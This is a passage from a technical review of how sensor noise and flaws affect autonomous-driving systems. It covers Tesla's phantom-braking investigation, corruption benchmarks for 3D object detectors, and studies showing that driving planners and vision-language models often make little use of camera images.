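| 6 | 248 | 75% | 11% | 42% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 62% | 18% | 60% |
| 14 | 0.08 | 51% | 24% | 72% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 14 removes almost all the false targets caused by noise, but the radar still reports the ghost in half the frames and now misses the pedestrian in 72% of them. A stricter threshold therefore works badly against this kind of artefact, because the ghost's echo is stronger than the pedestrian's.

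Requiring a target to appear in several consecutive frames filters out most noise, which rarely exceeds the threshold in the same place three times running. It is similarly limited against ghosts, which can persist for as long as the car drives beside the rail. It also delays detection. At 10 frames per second, confirming a target in two further frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres.

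### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

Drivers call sharp slowing for no visible reason "phantom braking". NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022. The *ODI Resume* (2022) reports 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and estimates that 416,000 cars were affected. The estimate later grew to 695,000.

A related fault, caused by a computing problem rather than sensor noise, had already led to a recall. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent an update to cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving, and some of them then braked or gave collision warnings for no reason. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars, according to Claims Journal (2021). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* traces the fault to a communication failure that made the neural networks processing the video run inconsistently and miscalculate the speeds of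 other vehicles.

According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), complaints in the larger investigation typically described vehicles slowing by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

By the end, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had supplied 25,731 incident records. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, and none involved a crash. NHTSA (2024) also asked Tesla for details of 148 video clips that a review had classed as false-positive slowdowns. The public letter does not give the total number of clips reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a false-positive rate from them.

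Tesla released two software updates to reduce unexpected braking, in February and March 2022. Complaints to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. NHTSA (2022) reported that it had received 758 complaints by 4 May 2022, more than twice as many as it had by February. NHTSA notes that complaints also rose with publicity about events such as the recall and the opening of the investigation.

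NHTSA dated its closing summary 29 June 2026 and announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The regulator said that the demonstrated hazard was low and that reports had fallen. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the vehicles behind had not come close enough to cause a collision. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

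A simple calculation partly supports this reasoning. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by 1.5 seconds. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), that is about 10 metres. A driver 30 metres behind would still have a gap of about 20 metres, but one 10 metres behind would have almost none.

The closing summary also treats automatic emergency braking as a separate matter, although NHTSA's 2024 letter included unnecessary emergency braking in the alleged defect. The low hazard rating therefore covers unrequested slowing under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, but not false emergency stops.

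The public documents do not establish why the cars braked. NHTSA says only that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing the radar would have removed a check on the cameras' false positives if the older system braked only when both sensors agreed, but NHTSA does not describe how the older system combined the two. It also does not publish braking rates per mile for cars with and without radar. The documents do not attribute the braking to radar ghosts, which cannot explain unexpected braking in a car that uses only cameras.

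Reports of shadows suggest the learned model may have mistaken them for obstacles. This would be a model error, not sensor noise, because a camera that shows a dark patch on the road is recording the scene correctly. However, people do much of their driving in daylight, when shadows are common, and NHTSA does not say how often the same cars crossed shadows without braking.

How the 2022 updates reduced unexpected braking, if they did, is also not public. Better recognition of shadows would have removed false positives without making the cars miss more real obstacles. A stricter threshold would also have removed false positives, but the cars would have missed more real obstacles, and counting complaints about unexpected braking would not reveal that increase.

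## Twenty-seven simulated corruptions and 24 detectors

The experiments described so far used different detectors, images and measures, so their results are hard to compare. A corruption benchmark tests many detectors on the same recordings with the same simulated flaws. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Researchers were still testing new methods on it in 2026.

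### How the benchmark works

Dong and colleagues added 27 kinds of corruption to recordings from three public driving datasets: KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. They corrupted only the validation recordings, which researchers set aside for testing, and left the training recordings clean. They named the corrupted versions KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
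| Sensor | 10 | missing lidar points, crosstalk, a reduced lidar field of view, random noise in lidar or camera |
| Motion | 3 | motion blur, distorted moving objects, errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own motion |
| Object | 8 | noise or gaps in the lidar points on an object, stretched or rotated objects |
| Alignment | 2 | camera and lidar data that do not match in space or time |

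Each corruption has five severities, which makes 135 variants. Random lidar noise, for example, is set at 2 to 10 centimetres, and lidar fog corresponds to visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50. The researchers chose the severities so that a person could still make out the objects, except in two corruptions that delete whole regions of lidar points.

KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, because KITTI labels only objects in front of the car and lacks the position and timing data that some corruptions need. The researchers tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C, ten on nuScenes-C and three on Waymo-C. They tested some designs on more than one data set, so the 24 detectors represent 19 designs.

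Recordings of real bad weather usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors from those in the training data, so a detector's lower score on them may have little to do with the weather. Simulated corruptions avoid this problem.

### Relative corruption error

A detector's score on corrupted data depends partly on how good the detector is on clean data. Dong and colleagues therefore also calculate the relative corruption error (RCE), which is the share of its clean score that a detector loses:

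RCE = (mAP on clean data − mAP on corrupted data) / mAP on clean data.

The formula applies to one corruption or to the average over all of them. The table shows mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severities. CenterPoint uses only lidar, BEVFormer uses only cameras, and the other three are fusion models that use both. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, so most errors are small and a few are large.

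| Corruption | CenterPoint | BEVFormer | FUTR3D | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | 41.65 | 64.17 | 66.38 | 68.45 |
| Rain | 56.08 | 24.97 | 58.40 | 65.35 | 66.13 |
| Fog | 43.78 | 32.76 | 53.19 | 53.67 | 54.10 |
| Gaussian lidar noise | 45.79 | – | 58.94 | 55.10 | 60.64 |
| Gaussian camera noise | – | 15.04 | 54.96 | 64.52 | 64.44 |
| Reduced lidar field of view | 20.84 | – | 26.32 | 24.63 | 27.17 |
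| Error in motion correction | 11.02 | – | 31.87 | 9.01 | 27.57 |
| Average of all corruptions | 49.81 | 22.79 | 56.99 | 58.73 | 61.03 |

Gaussian camera noise lowers BEVFormer's score from 41.65 on clean data to 15.04, a loss of 64%. The same noise lowers BEVFusion's score from 68.45 to 64.44, a loss of 6%. Errors in motion correction lower TransFusion's score from 66.38 to 9.01, a loss of 86%, which leaves it below the lidar-only CenterPoint.

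Average RCE is 45% for BEVFormer, 16% for CenterPoint and 11% to 12% for the fusion models. These averages are not strictly comparable, because CenterPoint's leaves out camera noise and BEVFormer's leaves out lidar noise. Comparing the models within a single row is safer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Dong and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the detectors' training data. Every lidar measures distance with small errors, so the training data already contain some ranging noise. Uniform noise, which never exceeds the chosen limit, lowers CenterPoint's score by only 5%, while Gaussian noise lowers it by 23%. At the same setting, Gaussian noise is about 1.7 times as strong and includes occasional large errors. CenterPoint therefore seems to tolerate only noise that is not much stronger than the noise in its training data.

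The effect of training data is clearer in rain. KITTI consists mainly of clear-weather scenes, while nuScenes includes rain. The lidar detector PointPillars loses 54% of its score in simulated rain on KITTI-C and nothing on nuScenes-C, although both benchmarks use the same rain simulation and rainfall rates. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. KITTI counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, whereas nuScenes checks only the distance between their centres.

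Errors in motion correction were probably rare in training. A car at 108 km/h travels 1.5 metres during a lidar sweep of a twentieth of a second, so software shifts the points to where they would be if the car had stood still. To simulate a faulty correction, the researchers added noise to the car's recorded position and orientation, including noise of 0.02 to 0.10 in the entries of the rotation matrix. The software multiplies these entries by the coordinates of each point, so an error of 0.02 moves a point 50 metres away by 1 metre, and an error of 0.10 moves it by 5 metres. The detectors are therefore failing on large displacements of distant points.

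Unfamiliarity is also not the only cause of large losses, since a reduced field of view removes all lidar points in some directions.

### Which sensor a fusion model relies on

The three fusion models respond differently to camera and lidar flaws. Averaged over three kinds of camera noise, FUTR3D loses 12.9% of its score, BEVFusion 5.3% and TransFusion 2.5%. With errors in motion correction, which affect only the lidar, the order reverses, and FUTR3D keeps the highest score and TransFusion the lowest. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the two sensors to different degrees, so a model that is more robust to camera flaws is less robust to lidar flaws.

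A more direct test is to remove one sensor completely. The table combines nuScenes mAP scores from three papers. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for TransFusion, CMT and MoME, *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports those for BEVFusion, and *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports those for the model of the same name.

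| Fusion model | Both sensors | Lidar missing | Cameras missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | about 50 | about 64 |

TransFusion and BEVFusion detect almost nothing without lidar, even with all six cameras working. BEVFormer scores 41.65 with cameras alone, so camera images can contain enough information for detection. The two fusion models have learned to use the images only as a supplement to the lidar.

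The cameras add about 5.3 points to TransFusion's score, and camera noise lowers it by 1.7 points on average, roughly a third of that gain. For BEVFusion, the corresponding figures are 10.5 and 3.6 points, also about a third. The calculation is rough because it mixes differently trained copies of each model, but it suggests that these models appear robust to camera noise largely because they make little use of the cameras.

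The results with a reduced lidar field of view support this reading. On average, the test keeps 42% of the lidar's full circle. CenterPoint keeps 35% of its score and BEVFusion keeps 40%, although BEVFusion's cameras still cover every direction. If BEVFusion could use its cameras where the lidar data are missing, and do as well there as BEVFormer, it might score around 50 instead of 27.

Newer models depend less on lidar, partly because their developers train them to handle missing data. Narayanan and colleagues randomly switched off a sensor with a probability of 15% during training, much as Bijelic and colleagues had done for fog. Without lidar, MambaFusion keeps 67% of its mAP, compared with less than 2% for BEVFusion.

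### Noise in both sensors at once

A second sensor can compensate for a noisy one only if its own data are good. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both the lidar and the camera data on KITTI-C, the fusion model Focals Conv did worse than lidar-only detectors, which camera noise cannot affect. The same happened in their simulated weather, which also corrupts both sensors. In snow, Focals Conv dropped from 85.88 to 34.77, while the lidar-only detector PV-RCNN dropped from 84.39 to 52.35. In fog, Focals Conv scored 44.55 and PV-RCNN 79.47.

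Fusion can also be worse than cameras alone, as Bijelic and colleagues found with two fusion models in real fog. In Waymo-C's simulated fog, TransFusion falls from 60.16 to 0.81 on the benchmark's main score, which also accounts for the direction an object faces. The camera-only BEVFormer falls only from 22.96 to 18.50. A lidar-only detector fails almost as completely as TransFusion, so the fusion model appears to have relied on the lidar even when the images were more useful.

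In nuScenes-C, by contrast, the fusion models stay ahead of CenterPoint in fog. Adding a sensor can therefore help or harm, depending on the training data and on how the model combines the sensors.

In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured how the effects of lidar and camera corruption combine. They applied heavy fog, snow and motion blur to the lidar data alone, the camera images alone, and both. The table shows how many points of mAP BEVFusion loses from its score of 68.5 on clean data.

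| Corruption | Lidar affected | Cameras affected | Sum of the two losses | Both affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In all three cases, the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses. When only one sensor has poor data, the other partly compensates, but neither can do so when both are affected. Tests that corrupt one sensor at a time therefore underestimate the effect of weather, which usually degrades both.

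### Training and repair

Developers often vary their training data to make a model more robust, for example by deleting parts of a recording or mixing two recordings. Dong and colleagues tried several such methods, and none reliably helped. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for one lidar detector. For Focals Conv, every combination they tried lowered the average score under corruption, from 71.87 to between 25 and 55.

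Training on the corruptions themselves works better. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a corrupted copy of each clean lidar recording, with rain, snow, noise, or too many or too few points. They ran seven existing detectors on each pair to measure how much the corruption changed the output, then trained new detectors on the least affected recordings first. Across two data sets, two detector designs and three classes of object, average precision under corruption rose by a mean of 4.0 points. They also made the networks smaller, which cut processing time by 14%.

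Thai and colleagues add small networks to a trained detector, instead of retraining it, to handle sensors that still deliver data but of poor quality. These networks correct the intermediate results that the detector computes from each sensor, just before it combines them. The corrections start at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training on corrupted data then adjusts only the added networks.

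On 20 of the KITTI-C corruptions, the repair raised Focals Conv's average score from 73.65 to 77.01 and added only 3.5 milliseconds to its 43.5-millisecond processing time. The score in snow rose from 34.56 to 54.70, which put the fusion model only slightly above PV-RCNN's 52.35 with lidar alone. For distorted moving objects, the score rose only from 28.20 to 29.16. The repair also cannot replace missing data. Without any lidar data, another detector, MoME, scored 42.1 with the repair and 42.4 without it.

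Essl and colleagues trained part of BEVFusion on a mix of recordings with both sensors, lidar only and cameras only. Their default version averages the two sensors' features when both are available. Its mAP rose from 1.1 to 20.0 without lidar and from 56.4 to 64.5 without cameras, and stayed about the same, at 67.4, with both sensors. The model performs better without cameras mainly because it now relies on them less. They add only about 3 points when the lidar is working.

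The same researchers tested their versions on MultiCorrupt, another benchmark based on nuScenes, which has ten kinds of corruption at three severities. They used five kinds: fewer lidar beams, camera fog, motion blur, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment. They measured the average share of its clean score that a model keeps, which is 1 minus RCE. The score is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each object's estimated position, size, direction and speed.

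According to the paper, BEVFusion kept 74.9%, an existing model called UniBEV kept 76.6%, and the new averaging version kept 76.8%. Recalculating from the paper's individual scores gives 76.3% for the averaging version, which would put it just behind UniBEV. Either way, its gain over BEVFusion is less than two percentage points.

### Methods designed around the test

The largest reported gains come from a method that uses the benchmark's own corruptions in training. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboDistill, a detector built around the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose image network trained on 11 million pictures. Song, Liu and colleagues first trained SAM further to reconstruct clean driving images from partly masked images with the corruptions defined by Dong and colleagues.

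| Model on KITTI-C | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv, the starting point | 34.77 | 41.30 | 44.55 |
| RoboDistill with the original SAM | 58.00 | 56.76 | 69.32 |
| RoboDistill with the extra training | 85.50 | 86.81 | 85.82 |

In snow, more than half of the total gain comes from the extra training. This training also introduced SAM to driving images, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain is due to the corruptions alone.

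Song and colleagues argue that a model should learn from bad weather, changing light and poor images because cars will often encounter them. This is a reasonable argument for training on simulated snow, but a model trained on one simulation of snow has an advantage in a test that uses the same simulation. Its score on that test does not show how it would handle real snow or a flaw that nobody thought to simulate.

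RoboDistill's camera-only version shows how much training matters. Gaussian camera noise lowers its nuScenes-C score by 6%, compared with 64% for BEVFormer. Dong and colleagues had taken the weakness of camera-only detectors as a sign that either lidar is indispensable or such detectors need to become more robust. The newer result favours the second interpretation, at least for noise the model has seen in training.

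Some of RoboDistill's scores need confirmation. Its 85.50 in KITTI-C's snow is surprisingly high, because the snow corrupts the lidar data too and no lidar-only detector in the original study scored above 53 in it. With a reduced field of view, the lidar-only version keeps 73% of its score on nuScenes-C, although it receives on average only 42% of the lidar's view, while CenterPoint keeps 35%. The researchers may have run this test differently. Their results table also lists KITTI-C scores for errors in motion correction, a corruption that KITTI-C does not include, and these scores are identical to those for nuScenes-C.

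Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on clean data. Their network separates the information that camera and lidar share, such as an object's position and size, from the information that only one of them provides. Three branches process the data, one for each sensor and one for both, and a small network sets the weight of each branch. The network keeps an average of 81.7% of its clean score across all their corruptions, compared with 77.4% for BEVFusion. In heavy fog that affects both sensors, it scores 63.9, against 58.9 for BEVFusion. These gains are much smaller than RoboDistill's, but they are better evidence of how a model handles flaws that were absent from its training data.

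### Current scores

Many papers report results on only part of the benchmark, so their averages do not match. The table uses 21 nuScenes-C corruptions for which all five models have results. For the first four models, the scores are averages over the five severities. MambaFusion's paper compares its results directly with those of the first three. RoboDistill's average comes from its published results for these 21 corruptions. RoboFusion is an earlier model by the same team.

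| Model | Clean | Corrupted | RCE | Reduced field of view | Error in motion correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 58.8 | 11.5% | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 61.4 | 10.4% | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| RoboFusion | 69.9 | 63.9 | 8.6% | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| RoboDistill | 70.5 | 66.0 | 6.4% | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 68.5 | 8.6% | 46.0 | 51.0 |

MambaFusion has the highest average score under corruption, while RoboDistill loses the smallest share of its clean score, partly because of the extra training. The newer models have improved most on the two corruptions that lowered scores the most in 2023, but they still lose between about a third and two fifths of their clean scores on each. Narayanan and colleagues report that MambaFusion scores lower than RoboFusion in snow (65.2 compared with 67.1) and attribute this to snow degrading both sensors at once.

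The table omits the repaired version of MoME because Thai and colleagues tested it only at the second-lowest severity. At that severity, the repair raised the average score over the same 21 corruptions from 62.2 to 63.2, but the score on clean data fell from 71.2 to 70.7. The table also omits Ding and colleagues' scores because their corruptions follow two other benchmarks.

Even tests with the same name can give different scores. When Thai and colleagues reran Focals Conv on KITTI-C, most scores were close to the originals, but the score for distorted moving objects was 28.20 instead of 49.14. Comparing a model before and after a change, with the same test software, is therefore more reliable than comparing scores from different papers.

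### Simple noise in place of sensor physics

Several of the simulated corruptions barely resemble real sensor failures. To simulate crosstalk, the benchmark shifts up to 2% of the lidar points at random, whereas the false points from a real second lidar depend on when its pulses arrive. It adds camera noise to finished images, a weakness it shares with the street-scene benchmark described earlier. To simulate sunlight, it draws a sun 30 to 70 pixels wide into the camera image. BEVFormer scores 41.68 with this sun, almost the same as on clean images, so the test is weak evidence of how a detector would handle glare like that in the Rimrock crash.

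The same settings can also have very different effects on different data sets. Misalignment between camera and lidar halves Focals Conv's score on KITTI-C but lowers the fusion models' scores on nuScenes-C by less than 1%. A model could lose so little because it corrects the misalignment or because it hardly uses the cameras. The second explanation does not fit FUTR3D well, since camera noise reduces its score by 12.9%. The simulated misalignment may also be too weak to test these models.

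Dong and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulated and real corruptions, but argue that no benchmark can include every real flaw and that controlled tests are useful even if the simulation is imperfect. They used physical models to simulate rain, snow and fog in lidar data, and they report that detectors rank similarly in simulated and real rain. For cameras, however, the scores themselves differ greatly. BEVFormer scores 24.97 in simulated rain but 43.95 on real rainy recordings, so the benchmark is better suited to comparing detectors than to predicting how well one will work in the rain.

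### What an average can hide

Thai and colleagues point out that a detector can have a low RCE simply because its clean score is low. If one detector drops from 70 to 60 and another from 60 to 54, the second has the lower RCE (10% compared with 14%), but the first still scores higher under corruption. In Essl and colleagues' tests, a version of their model that keeps the stronger of the two sensors' signals had a higher average score under corruption than the version that averages the signals (53.8 compared with 53.2), but it kept a smaller share of its clean score. Papers therefore need to report the clean and corrupted scores alongside RCE.

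An average over many corruptions can also hide a severe failure on one of them. Before the repair, MoME averaged 62.2 under corruption, but crosstalk cut its score from 71.2 to 10.8, even though the test shifted fewer than 1% of lidar points. BEVFusion and MambaFusion lose almost nothing to crosstalk. It is unclear why MoME is so sensitive to it, and the repair raised its crosstalk score only to 16.3.

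The failure is visible because Thai and colleagues published the score for each corruption as well as the average. Without crosstalk, MoME's RCE would be 9.0% instead of 12.6%, so the near-total failure adds less than four percentage points. A detector that found nothing under one of the 21 corruptions and lost nothing under the others would have an RCE of 4.8%, lower than that of any model in the table of current scores.

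## Driving models that make little use of the camera, or learn from its flaws

Unlike a detector, a planner that outputs only a path can often do well without sensor data. If the path stays the same when noise is added, the planner may be robust to the noise or may be making little use of the camera. To tell which, a tester also has to make a change that should affect the path, such as removing the image or putting an obstacle in the road.

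### Planning from the car's own speed

Researchers often test planners in open loop on nuScenes. The planner receives recorded camera images and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two established planners, UniAD and VAD, with a small network that receives no camera images.

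This network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, together called its ego status, and a command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 metres. VAD's was 0.37 and UniAD's 0.46, although both had ego status as well as camera images. Without ego status, VAD's error was 1.25 metres and UniAD's 1.03, both worse than the 0.83 metres from continuing straight ahead at the current speed.

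Li and colleagues then corrupted VAD's inputs. The last column gives the nuScenes detection score, which measures how well VAD still finds objects.

| Change to the input | Path error | Paths that hit an object | Paths that hit a kerb | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated glare | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
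| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |

Simulated rain lowers VAD's detection score by more than a third but adds only 8 centimetres to its path error. Blank images add only 9 centimetres, so the path hardly changes in rain mainly because it hardly depends on the images. Without the blank-image test, VAD would seem very tolerant of rain.

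The camera images add worryingly little, although replacing them with blank images still raised collisions by about two thirds and kerb strikes by half. Sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself, because any planner needs to know how fast the car is moving.

The test set allowed this partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, and partly because the recorded speed and acceleration come from a human driver who could see the road. If the driver is travelling at 10 metres per second and has begun to brake at 2 metres per second squared for a red light, then three seconds later the car will be 10 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3², or 21 metres, further on. A network can calculate this from the speed and acceleration without seeing the light, but in a self-driving car no human would have begun to brake.

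Images help more in turns. Li and colleagues built a simple planner that did not use ego status, and trained a second version to also map the road from the images. In turns, the mapping version's collision rate was 0.78%, compared with 2.25% for the plain version. On straight roads, the mapping version's rate was higher, at 0.91% compared with 0.40%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the plain version had the lower average collision rate.

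A planner can also do well on nuScenes while depending on its cameras. BridgeAD, the planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), has a path error of 0.59 metres and a collision rate of 0.09%, which rise to 2.76 metres and 1.83% when the images are blank.

### Plausible answers about a black image

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and some developers use them to explain or choose driving actions. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced the DriveBench benchmark in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* to test whether the models base such answers on the image. They tested 12 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine open models and two trained for driving. All date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how good today's models are.

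The benchmark has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from nuScenes, in four tasks: perception (how an object is moving), prediction (how it will move), planning (what the car can safely do) and behaviour (how the car will steer and how fast it will go). Xie and colleagues asked the questions with clean images, with 15 simulated corruptions and with completely black images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers from 0 to 100.

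On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. Because it did nearly as well without a usable image, its score under corruption is not evidence of robustness. Other models reacted differently. On prediction questions, the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 49.4 with clean images to 43.5 with corrupted ones and 5.6 with black ones.

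A grader may reward an explanation for being well written, so Xie and colleagues also counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The perception questions have three options, so guessing would get about 33% right. People answered 93.3% correctly with clean images.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct with black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
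| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well without the image as with it. The two lowest scores are below chance, perhaps because these models often declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image. On the behaviour questions, which have four options, the models scored only 23% to 37% even with clean images. Because they could barely do the task, the lack of a clear drop there is only weak evidence that they disregard the image.

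The models could give plausible answers without an image because the questions contain clues. A question names the camera and the object's position in the picture, and an object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably driving ahead. Common answers are also often right. DriveBench draws its questions from data in which 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement are "going straight", although Xie and colleagues rebalanced their selection. For open questions, general advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene. The grader gave one answer 86 points when it had only the marking scheme and the correct answer, but 60 when it also had the question and a description of the objects.

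Another benchmark, *DriveAction* (2025), shows the same weakness. GPT-4o chose the right driving action in 88.8% of cases with both visual and language information, 86.5% without the visual information, and 81.0% with neither.

In DriveBench, Xie and colleagues also tested whether models could detect degraded images. When asked which motion corruption an image contained, two versions of LLaVA-1.5 were right 71% and 80% of the time. Yet LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption. It could recognise a bad image but did not take this into account when answering. Mentioning the corruption in the question lowered most models' accuracy, by up to 14 percentage points for GPT-4o, and some models replied that they could not tell. Counting only correct answers penalises such replies, although in a car they could prompt a warning.

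### Newer models in closed loop

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also output a path for the car. In closed loop, a planner can no longer copy a human driver's braking, because the speed it receives results from its own earlier decisions. The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that AD-MLP, a network that uses only the car's own motion, completed none of them successfully, while BridgeAD completed 22.7%.

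He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested one VLA, Impromptu-VLA, in open loop and closed loop. In open loop, replacing the image with random noise raised the path error by 3.9%, and removing the image raised it by 7.1%. In closed loop, the same changes lowered the safety score by 5.4% and 14.6%. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did. This suggests that the model still used the coarse image and drove worse because of it.

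These closed-loop results are weak evidence because the model collided in 76.6% of the scenarios even with good images. Shuffling large blocks of the image data raised its safety score by 8%, so differences of this size may be due to chance or to more cautious driving.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans. The researchers placed a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in simulated scenes, and in the main set of scenes, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal image data, so the information had reached the model but had too little effect on its speed.

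To find out what did affect the speed, the researchers removed one input at a time from real recordings. In a set of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras, although steering depended much more on the cameras. The written reasoning also had little influence on speed. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

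The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In 24 scenes, the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 scenes. When the researchers fed the stopped car's exact position into the step that generates the path, there were no collisions, so the model was able to plan a stop. This helped diagnose the failure but was not a complete fix, because a car on the road would first have to detect the obstacle and identify it as relevant.

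Two other models also responded poorly. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was present. VaVAM, which receives no explicit speed data, reacted more by steering. It still collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 on the same scenes, and it left the road in most runs.

Newer models therefore use the cameras, and this is easier to see in closed-loop tests, but there is only weak evidence that they use them enough when the car needs to brake. Moderate camera noise might hardly change Alpamayo-1.5's braking, which an engineer could easily mistake for robustness.

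### Learning from a lens flaw

A model can also misuse camera data by learning from a flaw in the sensor. An early demonstration comes from an image network unrelated to driving. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained the network to predict which of eight positions one small patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They hoped that it would learn to recognise objects, since knowing what a cat looks like helps to place its ear relative to its eye. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random so that the network could not simply match up lines and textures.

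The network learned another shortcut from the coloured fringes that some cameras leave in their images. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which in these cameras makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The resulting fringes vary with position in the image, so the network could use them to work out where each patch had been relative to the lens, which made the rest of the task trivial.

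To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's position in the whole picture. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images lowers the measured error, so the more useful comparison is with the same test after they removed colour differences between green and magenta, when the error rose to 0.321.

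They removed these differences by subtracting each pixel's component along the colour direction (−1, 2, −1) in red, green and blue. For a slightly green pixel of (100, 130, 100), the component is 10 times this direction, since (−100 + 260 − 100)/6 = 10. Subtracting (−10, 20, −10) leaves (110, 110, 110), a neutral grey. The alternative was to replace two of the three colour channels with faint noise.

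*Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) reports that a network trained on a different task also recognised the fringes and used them as a shortcut. Making 67% of the training images greyscale reduced the problem, but removing colour completely also removed useful information, which made the network less useful for other tasks.

Direct evidence of this kind from driving models is scarce, but DriveBench contains one example. Xie and colleagues added simulated motion blur to a driving scene, and GPT-4o concluded from the blur that the car was "driving fast". The grader gave this answer full marks because the car was driving fast, although the added blur contained no information about its speed.

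In real images, blur depends on exposure time as well as speed, so a car at 50 km/h with an exposure of 20 milliseconds produces the same blur as one at 100 km/h with 10 milliseconds. A model that learned to judge speed from blur in daylight could therefore overestimate speed at night, when exposures are longer. It could also do worse after the carmaker fitted a better camera, because there would be less blur.

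### Better tests

One reply to these findings is that the tests were flawed. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that simulates the planned path for a few seconds and scores safety, comfort and progress instead of the distance from the human driver's path. It also leaves out most trivial scenes. Ego-status networks do much worse on it than planners that use cameras.

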